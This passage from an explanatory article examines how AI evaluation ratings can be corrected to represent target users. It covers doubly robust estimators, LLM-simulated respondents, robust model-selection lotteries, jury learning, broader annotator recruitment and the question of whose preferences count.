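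| right | wrong | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| wrong | wrong | 72.5 | +2.5 | 75 |

The remaining error is the error in the weight times the error in the prediction, averaged over the annotators. In the last row, this is 0.9 × 0.44 × 5 + 0.1 × (−4) × (−20) = 10. The remaining error is zero if either the weights or the predictions are correct for every annotator. It can also be small when both models are fairly good, even if neither is accurate enough alone.

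Guerdan and colleagues tested the estimator on artificial data and two partly real datasets. For PRISM, they took 1,000 real chatbot conversations but used GPT-5's ratings instead of human ones. For DICES, the American safety dataset, they used human ratings of 300 conversations. They made the annotators' sample differ from the target population in its conversations, demographic mix and dropouts. In the main tests, they created persona ratings by adding controlled errors to the ratings treated as true.

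The table shows average errors and coverage, which is the share of trials in which a 95% confidence interval contained the true value. Ideally, coverage would be 95%. RePPI is an earlier method that corrects an LLM's ratings using human ones but assumes that annotators and users are alike.

| Method | PRISM error (1–100 scale) | PRISM coverage | DICES error (1–4 scale) | DICES coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
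| Average of annotators' ratings | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Reweighting alone | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Persona ratings alone | 10.00 | 0% | 0.34 | 0% |
| Prediction model alone | 0.83 | 2% | 0.05 | 4% |
| RePPI | 0.63 | 66% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Doubly robust | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

The doubly robust estimator had the smallest errors and by far the best coverage, but its intervals contained the true value in only 86% of DICES trials, so they missed it about three times as often as they should. The version in the table estimates the weights directly. Another version, which separately estimated how common each type of rater is and how likely that type is to finish, covered the true value in only 32% of DICES trials.

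Reweighting alone did worse than no correction, but this was not a fair test of simple post-stratification. The weights had to reflect the content of the conversations as well as the raters' traits, and such weights are unstable. They also don't always average 1. If ratings average 70 and the weights average 0.64, the estimate is about 45, which is 25 points too low. Post-stratification by known group shares avoids this error because its weights always average 1.

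Personas alone probably did poorly because Guerdan and colleagues designed the test with most of the persona ratings shifted by about a tenth of the scale. They also tried real LLM personas on DICES. GPT-5's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.43 and GPT-4o mini's at 0.23, and the estimator's coverage was better with GPT-5.

The simulations do not test the hardest assumption, which is that annotators and target users with the same recorded traits judge alike. This held by design because both groups came from the same pool of ratings. If older users judge differently from older annotators, as in the synthetic voice example, the estimator can reproduce the error. It also estimates only a system's average rating, which helps a developer choose between finished systems but does not provide a corrected score for each output to use in training.

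### Simulated respondents as substitutes for people

If personas were accurate enough, developers would not need annotators from missing groups. Researchers can test their accuracy on a large scale by comparing simulated answers to opinion surveys with each group's real answers. The results are discouraging, though opinions may be harder or easier to simulate than ratings of transcripts.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested simulated survey respondents known as digital twins and found that they estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading LLMs with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. When prompted to answer as a member of a group, the models were less accurate than a rule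 that gives every group the survey's average answer. They were also less accurate for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work than for other people. A developer who used simulated respondents to represent missing groups would therefore get less accurate estimates for many of the people the remedy is meant to help.

The errors go in both directions. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a chapter of the Pew report, says that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between groups and make some answers look nearly universal. *Necessary for What?* (2026) found instead that models given people's demographic records made groups look too similar, especially religious and ethnic groups. Ratto's results suggest that both can be right, because the models exaggerated differences on some topics and shrank them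 on others. A developer therefore cannot fix the problem by stretching or shrinking every difference by the same amount.

Personas also vary too little within groups. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared people of the same sex, age group, education and region. Two real people chose the same pair of options 3.7% to 7.6% of the time, while two GPT-6-sol personas did so 46% to 47% of the time. A panel of a hundred such personas might contain only a few distinct opinions.

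A model can fail to predict individuals even when simpler methods can do so easily from real data. None of the LLMs in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) beat a simple lookup based on demographics on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, where the lookup was right 58.9% of the time. All of them did much worse than the lookup on the World Values Survey. Taday Morocho (2026) warns that a model can have good overall agreement and still fail in this way, because its errors can be concentrated in particular groups.

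### Why a poor substitute can still be useful

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, express a simulator's accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people who would estimate the answers equally well:

r = V/G,

where V is the average variance of one person's answer and G is the simulator's mean squared error, both summed over the possible answers. On a yes-or-no question with a 60/40 split, V is 0.48. A simulator that typically misses each share by 10 percentage points has a G of 0.02, so it is worth 24 respondents.

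The table shows results for 20 groups in an American weekly poll. The figures are numbers of respondents from the group concerned.

| Source of the estimate | Worth in respondents |
|---|---|
| Weakest of 11 GPT and Claude models, no poll results | 6 |
| Real overall result, used for every group | 15 |
| Strongest model (Claude Fable 5.2), no poll results | 27 |
| Strongest model, corrected arithmetically with the real overall result | 116 |
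| Strongest model, shown the real overall result | 163 |

The strongest unaided model beat the overall result, which seems to contradict Ratto. The choice of groups may explain the difference. Bang and colleagues included political parties, ideologies and voters for each 2024 candidate, whose opinions are often far from the average. For broad groups such as men and women, the overall result was worth 179 respondents and the best unaided model only 34. Ratto's groups, defined by traits such as sex, age and education, may also be closer to the average.

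The gain from the overall result comes mainly from cancelling errors. Suppose 40% of all respondents really support a policy, but a model predicts 55% overall and 65% for one group. The model's predicted gap between the group and all respondents is 10 points, so the corrected estimate for the group is 40% + 10 = 50%. If the true figure is 52%, the error falls from 13 points to 2. When the model's two errors are equally large and have a correlation of ρ, this correction multiplies its worth by

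1 / (2(1 − ρ)).

At a correlation of 0.8, the correction increases the value 2.5-fold, but below 0.5 it does harm. Correlations in the poll ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, so all the models benefited.

The doubly robust estimator relies on the same property of personas. A persona that always rates outputs 10 points too high is a bad substitute for a person, but a model with some human ratings can learn to subtract the 10 points. The persona is useful if its ratings rise and fall with people's. A persona that gives every output the average human rating needs no correction, but it adds no information about which outputs people prefer.

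The relative benefit of a simulator also shrinks as more people answer. With the best weights, combining n randomly sampled respondents with an independent simulator as informative as r respondents is equivalent to having n + r respondents. A simulator equivalent to 27 respondents more than doubles the information from 25 people but adds less than 3% to that from 1,000. Consistent with this, *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) found that human answers greatly improved LLM predictions, but that the corrected predictions were only slightly better than an equally large human sample alone. Most of the improvement over a raw simulation can therefore come from the human answers.

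Adding more simulators hardly helps. Across 961 questions from older surveys, the best model was as informative as 23 respondents and all 16 together were as informative as 25, because the models made similar errors. When the best model missed by more than five percentage points, the second best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. On surveys of Africa, Latin America and other populations with less presence online, even the best model was only as informative as 13 to 17 respondents. Bang and colleagues recommend keeping full human samples for these populations, which a narrow pool of annotators is also likely to miss.

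### Choosing models by their worst result

All the methods so far combine the groups into one estimate, so someone has to decide how much weight to give each group. Khalaf and colleagues developed robust lotteries for cases in which the right weights are uncertain. A lottery assigns each of several language models a probability of being chosen.

Their example has three models and two groups of users. Each number is a margin, the share of comparisons a model wins minus the share it loses, so 0.6 means the model wins 80% of comparisons and loses 20%.

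| Comparison | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 over model 2 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Model 2 over model 3 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Model 1 over model 3 | +0.6 | −0.6 |

If English speakers make up a share α of the data, model 1's pooled margin over model 3 is

0.6α − 0.6(1 − α) = 0.6(2α − 1).

Model 1's margin over model 3 changes sign when α, the share of English speakers, crosses one half. At 55% English speakers the margin is +0.06, and model 1 beats both rivals. At 45% it is −0.06, and the preferences form a cycle in which model 1 beats model 2, model 2 beats model 3, and model 3 beats model 1.

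An ordinary maximal lottery chooses probabilities so that the mix does not lose on average to any single model. When 55% of voters are English speakers, it always picks model 1. When 45% are, it picks models 1 and 3 about 48% of the time each and model 2 about 5% of the time. So a small change in who votes produces a very different recommendation, even though no one's preferences have changed.

A robust lottery instead maximises the worst result over a range of possible weights. The developer sets the range with a number between 0 and 1. At 0, the range contains only the observed shares. At 0.1, a tenth of the weight can move between groups, and at 1, the range includes any mix, even one made up entirely of Spanish speakers. At that setting, the best lottery here picks model 1 two-thirds of the time and model 2 one-third. Its worst margin is −0.2, a win rate of 40%. Always choosing model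 1 risks a margin of −0.6, a win rate of 20%, when Spanish speakers compare it with model 3.

To provide this protection, the lottery would give a third of users model 2, even though both groups prefer model 1 to it by 80% to 20%. Model 2 is included only because it beats model 3. A developer who knows each user's language could give English speakers model 1 every time. Robust lotteries therefore make more sense for choosing a few complementary models to offer than for assigning one to each user.

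Khalaf and colleagues also tested the method on 37,109 votes from LMArena, the public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena. The site records no demographics, so they grouped the votes by the language of the prompt: English (71% of votes), Polish, Russian or Chinese. The ordinary lottery put almost all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro. More robust lotteries spread the weight over several models. On votes the researchers had set aside, this improved win rates for the worst-served groups and modestly lowered them for the best-served groups. The researchers found a similar pattern in HUMAINE when they grouped participants by ethnicity.

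The evidence that language groups want different models is weaker. Khalaf and colleagues highlight pairs of models for which two randomly chosen groups would favour opposite models 42% to 47% of the time. But groups with no real preference would split this way about half the time by chance, and these were the most extreme of 253 pairs. For one pair, the Chinese group's preference was based on five votes. Focusing on the worst result makes small samples a bigger problem, because a group with few votes can look badly served by chance.

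### Juries and models of individual annotators

Jury learning makes developers choose explicitly how much weight each group's judgements receive. Gordon, Lam and colleagues introduced it in *Jury Learning* (2022) for tasks such as detecting toxic comments. Their system learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. A developer then specifies the make-up of a jury, for example six women and six men, and the system draws matching annotators, predicts their ratings and combines them. The developer can change the jury without retraining the system.

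In a field test, practitioners who chose their own juries made them more diverse, which changed 14% of the classifications. That is enough to matter to a moderator, but the new decisions may not be better. To show an improvement, researchers would have to ask members of the communities which decisions they prefer.

A jury resembles post-stratification because its seats act as weights. It can include only people who have already supplied ratings, so it cannot represent a group that supplied none. It also depends on accurate predictions for each juror. The equal-vote ensemble of fairness classifiers, which worked like a jury with one seat per group, improved accuracy for most groups but widened some of the gaps between them.

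Predicting individuals requires data about each of them. Orlikowski and colleagues found that giving a model raters' ID numbers improved its predictions for raters in its training data but not for new ones. Interviews are one way to get data about new people. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review, describes a study of 1,052 American adults by Park and colleagues. Models given only a person's demographics predicted 60.4% of their answers to survey questions. Adding an interview and other survey answers raised this to 72.8%. When people answered the same questions twice, their answers matched 79.5% of the time.

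These models capture much of what is stable in a person's answers, but someone has to recruit and interview each person first. If a developer needs ratings for only one set of transcripts, it would be simpler to ask the same people to rate it. Building the models makes more sense if the developer expects to need those people's judgements on many future outputs.

### Recruiting more people and showing them different answers

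Wider recruitment is the only remedy here that adds judgements from groups the original dataset missed. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), an early large attempt, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples designed to represent the British and American populations. Participants rated answers in 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The dataset links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can compare groups or reweight them.

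PRISM still had barriers to taking part. Its conversations were almost all in English, and 104 of its 1,500 participants completed the background survey but never rated anything. It averaged only 20 people per country, so it supports few conclusions about individual countries.

*Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, which changed the answers shown to annotators as well as the annotators themselves. The researchers first surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models. Recruiting a diverse panel therefore helps little if all the candidate answers reflect the same values. For example, if 30% of people would like advice that puts family duty first, but every candidate answer puts personal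 freedom first, their choices cannot reveal that preference.

Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by prompting a model to write deliberately varied candidate answers. Training methods learned people's varied preferences better from these answers than from ordinary ones. The published dataset contains almost 200,000 comparisons in several languages. Samples of transcripts need variety too, because if all the errors in a sample are equally easy for everyone to understand, even a perfectly representative panel of readers will seem to agree.

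### Who counts as the public

Every remedy requires a decision about whom the metric should represent, and statistics cannot settle that question. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) distinguishes a product's users from people who take part in paid studies or polls and from those who choose to report a problem. Each of these groups leaves people out. Usage data miss anyone who has given up on a product. Academic studies often pay up to $10 an hour, which Dai notes is below the minimum wage in 30 American states, and it is unclear how such pay affects who takes part.

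Even people who agree on who the users are may disagree about how much weight to give each group. If hearing viewers outnumber deaf viewers and the two groups prefer different caption styles, weighting every viewer equally favours the hearing viewers' preference. Giving deaf viewers more weight may be fairer, because hearing viewers can fall back on the sound.

The person who sets the weights can decide the winner, and in most of these methods that person is the developer. Canada's broadcasting regulator instead revised its caption standard with a working group that included deaf and hard-of-hearing organisations as well as broadcasters. Developers could also publish each group's results separately, along with the number of people each result is based on. Anyone who disagreed with the developer's weights could then apply their own and see whether the ranking changed.
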